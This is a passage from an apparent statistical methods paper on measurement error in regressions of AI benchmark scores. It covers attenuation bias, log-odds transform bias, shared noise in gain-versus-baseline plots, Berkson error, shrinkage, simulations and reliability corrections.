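The derivation assumes that the true values follow a straight line, that there are many models, and that the errors on either axis are unrelated to the true values on both axes. It does not require normal distributions or equally noisy scores. If some models' scores are noisier than others', the error variance and covariance become averages over the models.

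A nonlinear transform breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to true values. Transform bias in log-odds rises with true accuracy, so stronger models have a higher average error. When log-odds are on the horizontal axis, this spreads the points out and flattens the slope. For true accuracies evenly spaced in log-odds between 10% and 90%, on 100 questions, the bias makes the slope about 2% too flat when log-odds are on the horizontal axis and about 2% too steep when they are on the vertical axis. If both axes are log-odds from benchmarks with similar accuracies and numbers of questions, the two effects roughly cancel. The half-count correction removes most of this bias on either axis, but it does little to reduce attenuation, which depends on the variance of the errors rather than their average.

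Log-odds are noisiest for scores near 0% and 100%, so attenuation is stronger at the ends of a capability axis. A straight relationship between true values tends to flatten there in the measured data, and an analyst could mistake the flattening at the top for a slowdown.

### The reliability of log-odds scores

The noise variance of log-odds is 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.13 for 30 questions at an accuracy of 50%. Its effect on reliability depends on how much the models' true log-odds vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.13), or about 0.65, and if it is 1.5, the reliability is about 0.94. The table gives λ for three groups of models centred on 50%, using the noise variance at 50% for every model.

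| Standard deviation of true log-odds | Accuracy of the middle two thirds of models | λ, 30 questions | λ, 100 questions | λ, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% to 56% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 38% to 62% | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 18% to 82% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The figures in the bottom row are slightly too high, because a group this varied includes models that score far from 50%, where scores are noisier. If abilities are normally distributed, averaging the noise variance over the group lowers the figure for 30 questions from 0.94 to about 0.89.

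Attenuation is greatest in a narrow group of similar frontier models. If an analyst starts with all models, whose true capabilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and then keeps only recent ones from the leading developers, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true variance falls to a ninth while the noise in each score stays the same. With 30 questions and accuracy near 50%, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.94 in the full set and 0.65 in the recent one, so the relationship seems weaker at the frontier even though it hasn't changed.

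Reliability (λ) is lower when models score near the top of the benchmark. At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the noise variance is 0.11, and a group of models with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.86 at 50% accuracy. Correcting for guessing on four-option questions lowers reliability further. With 30 questions and the same standard deviation, it reduces λ from 0.65 to 0.53 at a corrected accuracy of 50%. Grouped questions also lower λ. With DROP's ninefold variance, 900 questions are as informative as 100 independent ones.

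The drop to 0.65 occurs if the analyst picks the narrow group by something unrelated to the errors, such as release date. If the analyst instead keeps the models with the highest measured scores on the horizontal axis, and abilities and errors are both normal, the slope stays at its value for the full set, because selecting points by their horizontal values does not bias a regression when the average relationship is a straight line. Within such a group, models with lower true ability tend to have had more luck, so errors and true values are no longer unrelated. Dividing the slope by a reliability calculated from that group's own spread would therefore overcorrect.

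The same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose compute estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Then λ is 0.92 for models whose true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, but only 0.5 for frontier models whose true compute has a standard deviation of a factor of two.

A capability index has no natural unit, and analysts often rescale it to a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show that this makes attenuation milder. Noise widens the spread of the index, and rescaling shrinks it again, which makes the slope steeper. The true slope is then multiplied by √λ instead of λ, so a reliability of 0.65 reduces it to 81% of its true value. An analyst who divides the slope on a rescaled index by λ will therefore get a slope that is too steep.

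### Four forms of shared noise

The table gives γ for several kinds of plot, and the slope that noise alone produces when β is 0 and λ is 0.8.

| Plot | γ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Results of two separate evaluations | 0 | 0 |
| A quantity that contains a score, against that score | 1 | 0.2 |
| A benchmark against an equal-weight index that includes it, with equal noise | 1 | 0.2 |
| The same benchmark against the index without it | 0 | 0 |
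| Gain against baseline | −1 | −0.2 |
| Log-odds of a 10% failure rate against log-odds of 50% accuracy | −0.56 | −0.11 |

**The same score on both axes.** If an analyst plots a score against itself, u and v are the same error, so γ is 1, and the slope is exactly 1 however noisy the score is. Even if all the models were equally capable, their scores would differ by chance and still lie on a perfect line. Plotting the score against a second evaluation with new questions would instead give a slope of λ, which is one way to measure reliability. Some derived quantities contain a whole score. For example, when the sum of a model's log-odds in mathematics and in coding is plotted against its log-odds in mathematics, γ is 1 because the mathematics error enters both axes in full.

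Suppose the horizontal axis is an index that averages k benchmark scores with independent errors of variance s², and the vertical axis is one of those scores. The index's error has variance s²/k, and its covariance with the outcome's error is also s²/k, because the outcome makes up one k-th of the index. The ratio of the covariance to the variance, γ, is therefore 1 for any k. Averaging more benchmarks still helps, because it makes the index more reliable and so gives γ less weight.

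If the benchmarks are not equally noisy, γ is the outcome's noise variance divided by the average noise variance of all k benchmarks. COPA accounts for about two thirds of the noise variance in the earlier nine-benchmark average, so plotting COPA accuracy against that average would give a γ of about 6.

Leaving the outcome out of the index makes γ zero if the remaining errors are independent, but attenuation remains. Suppose five benchmarks with 100 questions each all measure the same ability, with accuracies near 50% and true log-odds that have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the index includes the outcome, β and γ are both 1, so the shared noise exactly offsets the attenuation and the slope is correct. If the index uses only the other four benchmarks, its reliability is 0.96 and the slope is 4% too flat.

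Including the outcome in the average can also change the true slope. Suppose that four of the five benchmarks measure one ability and the fifth measures an unrelated ability with the same spread. Even with unlimited questions, regressing the fifth on the average of all five gives a slope of 0.29, because the fifth makes up a fifth of that average. This 0.29 is part of β, not noise bias, but it doesn't indicate that the two abilities are related.

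**Gain against baseline.** To find out which models benefit most from a new prompt or from further training, an analyst might plot each model's gain (its second score minus its first) against its first score. The gain contains the first score's error with a minus sign, so γ is −1 and the slope is λβ − (1 − λ). Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive the same expression for biological measurements. In their blood-pressure example, the reliability is about 0.69 and the slope is −0.31, even though the true change does not depend on the initial pressure.

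For benchmark scores, suppose every model truly gains 0.5 in log-odds and both evaluations have a reliability of 0.8. The measured gain then has a slope of −0.2 against the first score and +0.2 against the second, because the second score's error enters the gain with a plus sign. The same data seem to show both that weak models benefit most and that the models that benefited most are now the strongest.

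This pattern can be statistically significant. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that when two scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, the gain has a correlation of −√((1 − r)/2) with the baseline. In the benchmark example r is 0.8, so this correlation is −0.32, which is significant at the 5% level in a sample of 40 models. An analyst can avoid the shared noise by evaluating the baseline twice on separate questions, using one result for the axis and the other to calculate the gain.

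Clifton and Clifton also warn that transforming scores can change the order of the gains. An increase from 50% to 60% is larger than one from 85% to 93% in accuracy, but smaller in log-odds. A true slope of zero on one scale may not be zero on the other, so the analyst has to choose the scale before asking whether gains depend on the baseline.

**A kind of failure against accuracy.** The outcome could be the share of questions that a model refuses to answer, or answers with an invented fact, with accuracy on the same questions as the horizontal axis. Let p be the true accuracy and q the true rate of this failure. No answer can be both right and a failure, so a run with more right answers by chance has fewer chances to fail, and the covariance of the two measured shares is −pq/n. The errors in the log-odds are these errors divided by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), so their covariance is −1/(n(1 −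 p)(1 − q)). Dividing by the variance of the horizontal error, 1/(np(1 − p)), gives

γ = −p/(1 − q)

At an accuracy of 50% and a failure rate of 10%, γ is −0.56. For strong models it is close to −1, for example −0.95 at an accuracy of 90% and a failure rate of 5%. If every wrong answer counts as the failure, q is 1 − p, so one axis is the reverse of the other and γ is exactly −1.

Without the transform, γ is −q/(1 − p), the negative of the share of wrong answers that are of this kind. The analyst can remove this shared noise by counting these failures as a share of wrong answers. The number of wrong answers still depends on luck, but that number does not affect the average share that are refusals or inventions. The new measure describes how a model behaves when it does not give the right answer, rather than how often it fails in this way.

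### From spurious correlation to mathematical coupling

In 1897, Karl Pearson described the effect of a shared term. He showed that if three unrelated quantities vary by the same proportion, dividing two of them by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5, according to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016). On a log scale, each ratio is a difference between two terms of equal variance, and one of those terms is common to both ratios, so half the variance of each ratio is shared. In the notation used here, γ is 0.5, and λ is 0 because there are no real differences.

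Pearson illustrated this with a story that *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells. A biologist divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone and expects a high correlation between the two ratios to confirm that the bones belong together. An imp has shuffled the bones between skeletons, but the correlation is still high. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, used the example of bones grouped at random and adopted Pearson's name for the result, "spurious correlation".

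In medicine this is usually called "mathematical coupling". Archie (1981), in *Mathematic coupling of data*, warned surgeons that a relationship can be misleading when one or both variables are calculated from other measurements. Tu describes a study in which the hormones aldosterone and renin had a correlation of about 0.22, but the ratio of aldosterone to renin had a correlation of −0.84 with renin. A plot of benchmark score per unit of compute against compute has the same structure. On logarithmic scales, overestimating compute moves a model's point right and down by the same amount, so γ is −1.

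Testing against the wrong null hypothesis can reverse a conclusion. Tu reanalysed 47 dental lesions in which the percentage improvement had a correlation of 0.354 with the initial depth. If percentage improvement did not depend on depth, the expected correlation would be 0.63. The observed value is significantly below that, so deeper lesions improved less, whereas a test against zero would suggest that they improved more. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that many trials of blood-pressure drugs found larger falls in patients with higher initial pressure, which led to the conclusion that the drugs were more potent for them. The association disappeared under what appeared to be more appropriate analyses.

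Coupling can occur without any measurement error. The MRC CBU guidance note *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* gives the standard case, in which two scores are independent and equally variable, but the first has a correlation of about 0.71 with the first minus the second. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* demonstrates the effect with 100 simulated people whose total and resting energy use were unrelated. Subtracting resting use from total use gave an "activity" figure that was negatively correlated with resting use, as if the body were saving energy elsewhere.

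The distinction still matters in a dispute about stroke patients, whose recovery often seems proportional to their initial impairment. *Recovery after stroke* shows that if final scores vary much less than initial ones, the correlation between baseline and change must be close to −1. The same would happen on a benchmark where nearly every model ends up close to 100%, since the gain is then roughly 100% minus the baseline. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* treats the coupling of measurement errors separately and points out that the change still contains the baseline's error even when it has its own symbol. In the formula for the slope, β includes coupling between true values, while γ includes only coupling between errors. Adding benchmark questions reduces the effect of shared errors but does not change the true slope.

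### When the axis is a shrunken estimate

Attenuation depends on the direction in which the error works. With *classical error*, the measured value is the true value plus noise. With *Berkson error*, the true value is the recorded value plus a deviation unrelated to it:

X = x + e

The covariance of x with Y is then β times the variance of x, so the slope is β with no attenuation. The recorded values vary less than the true ones, whereas classical errors make measured values vary more.

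Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated both cases 1,000 times with 3,000 observations and a true slope of 0.8. With classical noise, where the true values had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.7, the estimated slope averaged 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. With Berkson error, the estimated slope averaged 0.80, and 96% of the intervals contained the true slope.

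Compute estimates can have classical or Berkson error. An analyst who estimates a model's compute from imprecise reports of its hardware and training time introduces roughly classical error. If the analyst knows only the model's price and assigns it the average compute of models at that price, the model's true compute will scatter around the assigned value, which is Berkson error. A mix of the two in a data set will attenuate the estimated slope less than purely classical error of the same total size.

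Statistical models that estimate capability often pull uncertain scores toward the average (*shrinkage*). Multiplying each score's distance from the average by λ turns classical error into Berkson error when abilities and noise are normal, and the slope becomes λβ/λ, or β. In Arslan's simulation, this gave an average slope of 0.80. Regressions on a shrunken index may therefore need no correction for attenuation, and an unneeded correction will make the slope too steep.

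The shrinkage factor has to suit the models in the regression. Suppose an index shrinks scores by a factor of 0.94, which is right for the broad group with a standard deviation of 1.5 and 30 questions per model. If an analyst then uses only a narrow group, chosen by release date, whose reliability is 0.65, the estimated slope is 69% of the true slope (0.65/0.94).

Shrinkage also makes shared noise worse. It divides the whole slope by λ, giving

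slope → β + γ(1 − λ)/λ

When β is 0, γ is 1 and λ is 0.8, the slope is 0.25 instead of 0.2. A shrunken index that includes the outcome benchmark can therefore exaggerate a trend more than a plain average of the same scores.

### Noise in a control variable

Analysts often want to know whether one group of models does better than another of equal capability or equal compute. They then regress the outcome on a noisy control variable and an indicator for the group. Suppose that β is the true effect of the control variable, that the first group's true average on it exceeds the second's by Δ, and that λ is the reliability within groups. With separate noise, the regression estimates the effect of the control as λβ, so it accounts for only λβΔ of the βΔ by which the groups differ for that reason. The rest goes into the group coefficient:

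bias in the group coefficient = (1 − λ)βΔ

With β = 1 and λ = 0.65, a developer whose models are truly better by 1 in log-odds appears to have an extra advantage of 0.35, even though its models do exactly as well as their capability predicts. With shared noise, the bias is (1 − λ)(β − γ)Δ, which is zero when γ = β and twice as large as with separate noise when γ = −β. *mecor* (2021), a paper on software for correcting measurement error, gives a general form in which noise in one variable can bias every coefficient in a regression.

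Random assignment makes the groups' true baselines equal on average, so Δ is zero and noise in the control causes no bias on average. Clifton and Clifton's recommendation to control for the baseline in every randomised trial can therefore be right even though, as Fontanari and Santos warn, errors in the baseline can bias the estimated effect of a treatment. Models aren't assigned to developers at random, so the recommendation doesn't apply to comparisons between developers.

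Shrinking each control separately does not remove the bias if the controls are correlated. Arslan simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.5 and true effects of 0.6 and 0.4. Classical noise reduced the estimates to 0.43 and 0.33. Shrinking each predictor by its own reliability raised them to 0.64 and 0.49, both too high. Predicting each true value from both noisy measurements together gave 0.60 and 0.40.

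Adding control variables can also lower λ, because they remove real variation from the horizontal variable but leave its noise. If compute has a reliability of 0.8 and the release date explains half of its true variance, the reliability among models released at the same time is 0.67. The developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimate, after controlling for compute and release period, could have this bias. If their slope of 0.79 is the true one and the reliability is 0.67, a developer that truly uses ten times as much compute as its contemporaries would gain a spurious advantage of 0.26 in log-odds.

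The same formula applies to trends over time when Δ is the yearly growth in true compute. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the regression misattributes 0.13 log-odds per year of compute-driven progress to the passage of time or to better methods.

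## Simulations with a known slope, and the corrections they test

Analysts who simulate benchmark scores set the true slope themselves, so they can measure each method's error in estimating it exactly. The published simulations below each test one part of the problem, mostly how well a correction accounts for noise in the horizontal-axis variable. The following simulation combines binomial scores, log-odds and shared noise, and the formulas derived above predict its results.

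### A recipe

The first version has noise only in the vertical scores.

1. Take 100 models, with 20 at each of the true accuracies 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Use their true log-odds as the horizontal axis, which makes the true slope 1.
2. Draw each model's number of right answers out of 100 from a binomial distribution.
3. Fit one line to the raw log-odds, a second to the half-count log-odds, and a third to the counts by binomial likelihood.
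4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and average each method's slopes.

The average slope should be 1.02 for raw log-odds and 1.00 for the other two methods. The repeats are necessary because, with 100 models, the scatter of a single slope is as large as the bias. Averaging a thousand slopes reduces the scatter of the average to 0.06%. A thousand repeats should also produce about one score of exactly 0 or 100, so the analyst needs a rule for such scores in advance.

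A useful check is to run the recipe once without noise, giving every model exactly its expected number of right answers. Raw log-odds and the likelihood fit should then both return a slope of 1. The half-count fit should return 0.98, because it still corrects for noise.

A noise-free simulation can also expose faults in the fitted curve. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested a popular way of estimating how much training data a given compute budget needs. The method fits a parabola to the losses at each budget and then a line through the logarithms of the parabolas' lowest points. On noise-free data from a published formula for loss, it made two errors that more data would not have fixed. The line had the right slope but the wrong height, and with the widest range of model sizes it predicted about 5% too few training tokens. The slope was also wrong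 when the sampled model sizes drifted away from the best size as compute grew.

The second version of the recipe adds noise to the values on the horizontal axis, and the effect is visible only in a narrower group of models.

1. Draw a true log-odds θ for each of 1,000 models from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.
2. Give each model true log-odds of θ on the horizontal benchmark and βθ on the vertical one.
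3. Add a *run effect* with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the log-odds on each benchmark. It stands for anything that helps or hurts all the answers in a run, such as the prompt wording. Draw it separately for each benchmark in one set of simulations, and use the same value for both benchmarks in another.
4. Draw the counts out of 100, convert them to half-count log-odds and fit a line.

A run effect of 0.2 moves a middling model's accuracy by 5 percentage points. Real effects vary a lot between models. Li and Ni found that accuracy on ARC-Easy varied by 26 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B across 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples.

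In these simulations the reliability λ is about 0.75. The ratio γ is 0 when the run effects are separate and about 0.48 when they are the same, which leads to these predictions:

| True slope β | Predicted slope, separate run effects | Predicted slope, same run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

At a true slope of 0.5, the biases from attenuation and shared noise happen to cancel. Simulating only that slope would make sharing a run look harmless, so it is best to simulate several.

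### Fitting the counts directly

Kadie (1995) gave an early argument for fitting learning curves by binomial likelihood in *Seer*, a doctoral thesis on predicting how many training examples a program needs to reach a given accuracy. One example uses six test answers, two each after 100, 150 and 200 training examples. A candidate curve predicts accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% at those three points. One answer is wrong at 100 examples and one at 150, so the curve's likelihood is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.027. A curve with a higher likelihood fits better.

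Kadie objects to transforming scores and then fitting a line because the method fails at perfect scores, such as five out of five. Kadie also objects that least squares finds the most probable curve only if errors are continuous and equally variable. Errors in counts of right answers are not, especially on small tests or near 100%.

The thesis says that taking the logarithm of the error rate tends to make the variance more constant. For binomial noise at high accuracies, it makes the variance less constant. As accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, the variance of measured accuracy falls by a factor of 25, but the variance of the log error rate, p/(n(1 − p)), rises by a factor of 99.

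The likelihood fit can handle scores of 0% and 100% without a special rule, and its bias should be less than 0.1% in the first version of the recipe. It does not correct anything on the horizontal axis. In the second version, with β = 1 and separate run effects, it should give a slope of about 0.74, slightly worse than the 0.75 from half-count log-odds.

A similar but larger difference arises in real data. A binomial fit assumes that every model lies exactly on the curve, but real models with equal compute differ in ability. The fit follows the average accuracy at each level of compute, so its slope flattens just as it does when questions differ in difficulty. Near 50% accuracy, the same approximate formula applies, with σ now the standard deviation of the models' true log-odds around the line. The slope is 4% flatter when σ is 0.5 and 14% flatter when σ is 1.

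Fitting the same curve to the true accuracies would produce this flattening too, so it isn't noise bias. But it can easily be larger than the 2% bias that switching from raw log-odds was meant to remove. An analyst who wants the average change in log-odds should either use half-count log-odds or include normally distributed scatter around the line in the likelihood.

The scatter also makes a binomial fit overconfident. It treats a model with 10,000 questions as a hundred times as informative as one with 100, although neither tells the analyst more than one model's position relative to the line. A *beta-binomial* fit lets the true accuracies at each position vary according to a beta distribution, which has the same effect on the variance as a correlation ρ between a model's answers. A model's n questions then count as

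n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 100 questions count as 50 and 10,000 count as 99. If every model answers 1,000 questions, the standard error of the slope is about 3.3 times what the binomial fit reports. The usual beta-binomial regression still describes average accuracy, though, so it corrects the confidence interval without undoing the flattening.

The beta-binomial model also assumes that the extra variation is all of one kind. Li and Ni used this model to check how consistently language models found the same questions hard under different prompts. Its estimates were within 0.05 of a simpler method's for 14 of 15 language models. For Llama-3.2-3B they differed by 0.12. Two worked examples in the prompt made that language model much worse, and the beta-binomial model treated this systematic drop as ordinary variation between prompts.

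Neither likelihood accounts for models usually answering the same questions. Kadie similarly reused test cases at different training sizes, and warned that this ruled out some statistical conclusions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every model's score, which mostly moves the line up and has less effect on its slope.

Whether to take the logarithm of training loss before fitting depends on the noise. If the noise has the same variance at every loss, least squares on the loss itself is the maximum likelihood fit. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence in the residuals of six real sets of training runs that the noise varied with the compute budget, so they fitted the loss directly. They say that leaving out the logarithm was necessary for unbiased estimates in their simulations.

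The bias from taking a logarithm depends on whether the analyst first subtracts the floor, the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. For noise with standard deviation s, the expansion gives a bias of −s²/(2L²) in the logarithm of a loss L. For a loss of 2 and noise of 0.01, that is about −0.00001. If subtracting the floor leaves only 0.05, the bias is −0.02. A line between an excess loss of 0.5 and one of 0.05 would be nearly 1% too steep.

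Searching over fewer parameters addresses the objection that direct fits are hard to compute. The usual formula for loss has five parameters, but once the two exponents are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the other three, so the computer only has to search over the exponents. For the most lopsided loss formula that Czech and colleagues tried, changing some combinations of the five parameters barely changed the quality of the fit. Searching over only the exponents reduced the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions of the search from about 3.5 × 10^11 to 11.

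### Weighting by precision

Weights calculated from each model's own score depend on the same random error as the score, which flattens the fitted line. To avoid this, the analyst fits an unweighted line, calculates each model's weight from the accuracy that the line predicts, and fits again. With many models, one model's error barely moves the line, so weights and errors are nearly independent. In the first version of the recipe, half-count log-odds then give 1.00, and raw log-odds give 1.02.

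Weighting helps little when models scatter around the line, because the ideal weight is one over the sum of the noise variance and the scatter variance. With 100 questions and no scatter, a model at 50% accuracy would get 2.8 times the weight of one at 10%. If true log-odds scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and equal weights do nearly as well.

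### Separate questions for the two axes

If both axes come from one benchmark, the analyst can split its questions at random and use one half for the horizontal axis and the other for the vertical axis. Luck with one half's questions then no longer affects the other axis, so γ becomes zero. Each group of related questions, such as several about one passage, has to stay in the same half, because otherwise luck with that passage would affect both axes.

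The cost is a noisier axis. Halving the questions doubles the noise variance and reduces the reliability from λ to

λ / (2 − λ)

For example, a reliability of 0.86 for the full benchmark becomes 0.75 for each half. Splitting the benchmark without a further correction can therefore make the slope estimate worse. When β and γ are both 1, the slope from the full benchmark is exactly right and the slope from the halves is 25% too flat. The analyst can correct this using the correlation between the two halves' scores for the same quantity, which estimates the halves' reliability.

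Splitting questions does not separate errors that affect a whole run. Li and Ni simulated two measurements with a single-run reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.7, and averaged each over the same two runs before correcting for noise. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the corrected estimate by 0.15, and a correlation of 0.6 raised it by 0.29. The formula for a slope corrected for reliability predicts nearly the same excess, γ(1 − λ)/λ, where γ is the correlation between the errors and λ is the reliability. With λ equal to 2/3 for an average of two runs, the predictions are 0.15 and 0.30. Li and Ni recommend taking the two measurements from different runs, which for benchmarks would mean running the model again with another prompt or comparing models trained from different seeds.

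A second simulation by Li and Ni shows an error that a reliability correction alone cannot remove. In it, 400 objects each move 20 steps, and the analyst estimates whether a step tends to continue in the direction of the one before. Noise in an observed position lengthens one step and shortens the next, so successive steps seem to reverse each other. Estimates from one set of observations missed the true value by 0.44 on average, and their range did not include it in any of 27 settings. Dividing by a reliability would only rescale this error, because the shared noise adds a term to the estimate. Li and Ni instead compared each step in one set of observations with the next step in an independent set, then divided by a reliability, which reduced the average error to 0.0007.

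Successive model releases have the same structure. If luck raises a model's score, its measured gain over its predecessor is too large and its successor's measured gain is too small. A developer would then seem to alternate between large and small improvements even if true progress were steady.

### Dividing by reliability

With separate noise, the fitted slope is λβ, and dividing it by λ gives β. The difficulty is that λ has to be estimated.

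One way to estimate reliability is to calculate the noise variance from the binomial formula, but this leaves out run effects. In the second version of the recipe, it would give a reliability of 0.87 instead of 0.75, and a corrected slope of 0.86 instead of the true 1. The other way is to evaluate each model several times with different prompts or seeds, and compare the variation within models with the variation between them. This includes every source of noise that the analyst varies, but the estimate is noisy and can be negative.

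Li and Ni ran into this problem when they correlated two scores of how hard training images are, separately within each of 100 image classes. The textbook correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the mean squared error is still infinite when the reliabilities are estimated from different runs than the correlation, counting only the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. Separate runs do not help because the problem is in the denominator alone. The squared correction contains one over the estimated reliability, and the average of that fraction is infinite if the probability that the estimate falls between zero and any small positive number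 is at least proportional to that number.

A slope correction divides by the estimated reliability instead of its square root. By the same argument, even the average size of the corrected slope is infinite, so it has no finite bias. This matters mainly for small groups of similar models, because the chance of a reliability estimate close to zero falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

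Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. The rule divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities, which makes the correction conservative. They compare it with other methods in simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and three measurements per unit.

| Units | Reliability of the averages | Uncorrected error | Error with the gated rule |
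|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.048 |

With 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the gated rule made no correction in 87% of runs. The textbook correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, even after the researchers cut impossible values back to 1 or −1. With 500 units, the gated rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The typical error, taken as the square root, fell from 0.32 to 0.22, which was still more than half the size of the true correlation.

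Nearly all of the error in the uncorrected estimate is bias. A reliability of 0.2 shrinks the correlation from 0.4 to 0.08, a bias of 0.32, which is 0.10 when squared. Collecting more units would not reduce this bias, but it would improve the estimate of the reliability.

The rule loses accuracy when the true correlation is strong. At a correlation of 0.8 with 50 units, its error was 0.42, against 0.29 for a method that always corrects but keeps the reliabilities from falling below a floor chosen by simulation. At a reliability of 0.2, intervals for the true correlation averaged about 1.9 wide, nearly the full range from −1 to 1. These tests concern correlations, so the error figures do not carry over directly to slopes.

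### Corrections for a rescaled index

If the horizontal axis is an index scaled to a standard deviation of 1, noise multiplies the slope by √λ, and two standard corrections give the wrong slope. Jerzak and Jessee show this with survey data.

The first correction is the *method of composition*. A statistical model gives each respondent a range of plausible values for the trait instead of a single score. The analyst draws a value for everyone, runs the regression, repeats this many times and pools the slopes. This is meant to carry uncertainty about the trait into the result, but each draw adds random variation to the best estimate, and extra variation in the predictor flattens the slope further. If the trait and the noise are normal, the average slope is λβ, where λ is the reliability and β is the true slope. With a reliability of 0.65, the analyst recovers 65% of the true slope, compared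 with 81% when ignoring the noise.

The second is *instrumental variables*. The analyst makes two indices from separate questions and uses one to predict the other, so that only what they share enters the regression. This works for scores in their original units, but rescaling already undoes part of the attenuation, so on rescaled scores the method overcorrects and gives β/√λ.

Jerzak and Jessee propose dividing the slope on a half-length index by the square root of the correlation between the two halves. They average the results for both halves, then take the median over all possible splits. They apply the methods to 3,059 people in a 2024 American election survey, where they measure political knowledge with four factual questions and relate it to whether people see voting as a duty.

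| Method | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Method of composition | 0.20 |
| No correction | 0.42 |
| Split-half correction | 0.62 |
| Instrumental variables | 1.27 |

The true slope is unknown here, but the pattern fits the formulas. In one split, the halves had a correlation of 0.25, so instrumental variables should give about twice the true slope, and the estimate of 1.27 is about twice 0.62.

The simulations had a known slope of 0.40. With six questions, the uncorrected slope was about 0.10 too low, and this bias changed little between samples of 100 and 10,000 people. The split-half correction had very little bias at any sample size. The method of composition did worse than no correction.

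Using this correction on a capability index requires two halves of the index that measure the same ability. If one half is mostly mathematics and the other mostly coding, real differences between the two abilities lower the correlation between the halves, and the correction treats those differences as noise.

### Corrections for gains against a baseline

When an analyst plots gains against a baseline, shared noise gives a slope of λ − 1 even if every model truly gains the same amount. Fontanari and Santos examined two corrections for this.

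Berry and colleagues proposed a correction in 1984 that needs only the two sets of scores. It multiplies the baseline by the correlation between the two sets, subtracts that from the second score, and regresses the result on the baseline. This always raises the slope by one minus the correlation. But the correlation is also below 1 when subjects truly respond differently, and the method treats those real differences as noise. In the blood-pressure example with no true relationship, it changes the slope from −0.31 to about 0.1. If the same patients were measured perfectly, no correction would be necessary, but according to Fontanari and Santos's formula, the method would still give a slope of 0.19. For benchmarks, the method would go wrong whenever some models truly benefit more than others from a new prompt or further training.

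Blomqvist's correction, from 1977, needs a separate estimate of the noise. In terms of reliability, it is

(fitted slope + 1 − λ) / λ

Dividing the uncorrected slope by λ gives the right slope on average when λ is known, but multiplies the variance by 1/λ². With 100 simulated patients and a reliability of 0.69, Fontanari and Santos found a variance of about 0.020, twice that of the uncorrected slope. With fewer than 50 patients, the method occasionally produced extreme values.

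They conclude that the uncorrected slope is often more reliable in small samples. In their example with 100 patients, though, the corrected slope is clearly more accurate. The uncorrected slope has a bias of −0.31, so its mean squared error is about 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, more than five times that of the corrected slope. The advantage is smaller when the true slope is −0.5, where the mean squared error is about 0.03 without the correction and 0.016 with it. It disappears near −1, where there is no bias to remove.

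Their preferred method is to leave the slope uncorrected and compare it with λ − 1 instead of zero. If the reliability λ is 0.8, an analyst would test whether a slope of −0.3 is significantly below −0.2. This method tests whether gains depend on the baseline but doesn't estimate how strongly, and it still requires a value for λ.

### Adding noise and extrapolating

*Simulation-extrapolation* measures how quickly added noise flattens a slope. The analyst adds random errors to the horizontal-axis values to double and then triple the noise variance, fits a line each time, and extrapolates the slopes back to zero noise.

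With a true slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.75, the formula gives slopes of 0.75 with the original noise variance, 0.60 with twice that variance and 0.50 with three times that variance. A straight line through the first two points gives an estimate of 0.90 at zero noise, and a parabola through all three gives 0.95. Only a curve with the same form as the attenuation formula gives 1. The method therefore tends to undercorrect when the noise is large and the analyst extrapolates with a simple curve.

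The analyst also needs to know the original noise variance. The method cannot remove noise shared by both axes, because the errors it adds are independent of the vertical axis. In the second version of the recipe, where the same run effect enters both axes, even a perfect extrapolation would give a slope of 1.16 when the true slope is 1, and 0.16 when it is 0.

An analyst who has the results for individual benchmark questions can avoid part of this problem by discarding questions at random instead of adding artificial errors. Keeping half the questions doubles the noise variance, and keeping a third triples it. If both axes use the same questions, their shared noise grows in proportion too, and so does transform bias as long as the expansion holds. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of questions should therefore reduce all three errors, but run effects would remain because they do not shrink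 with more questions.

### Modelling both axes at once

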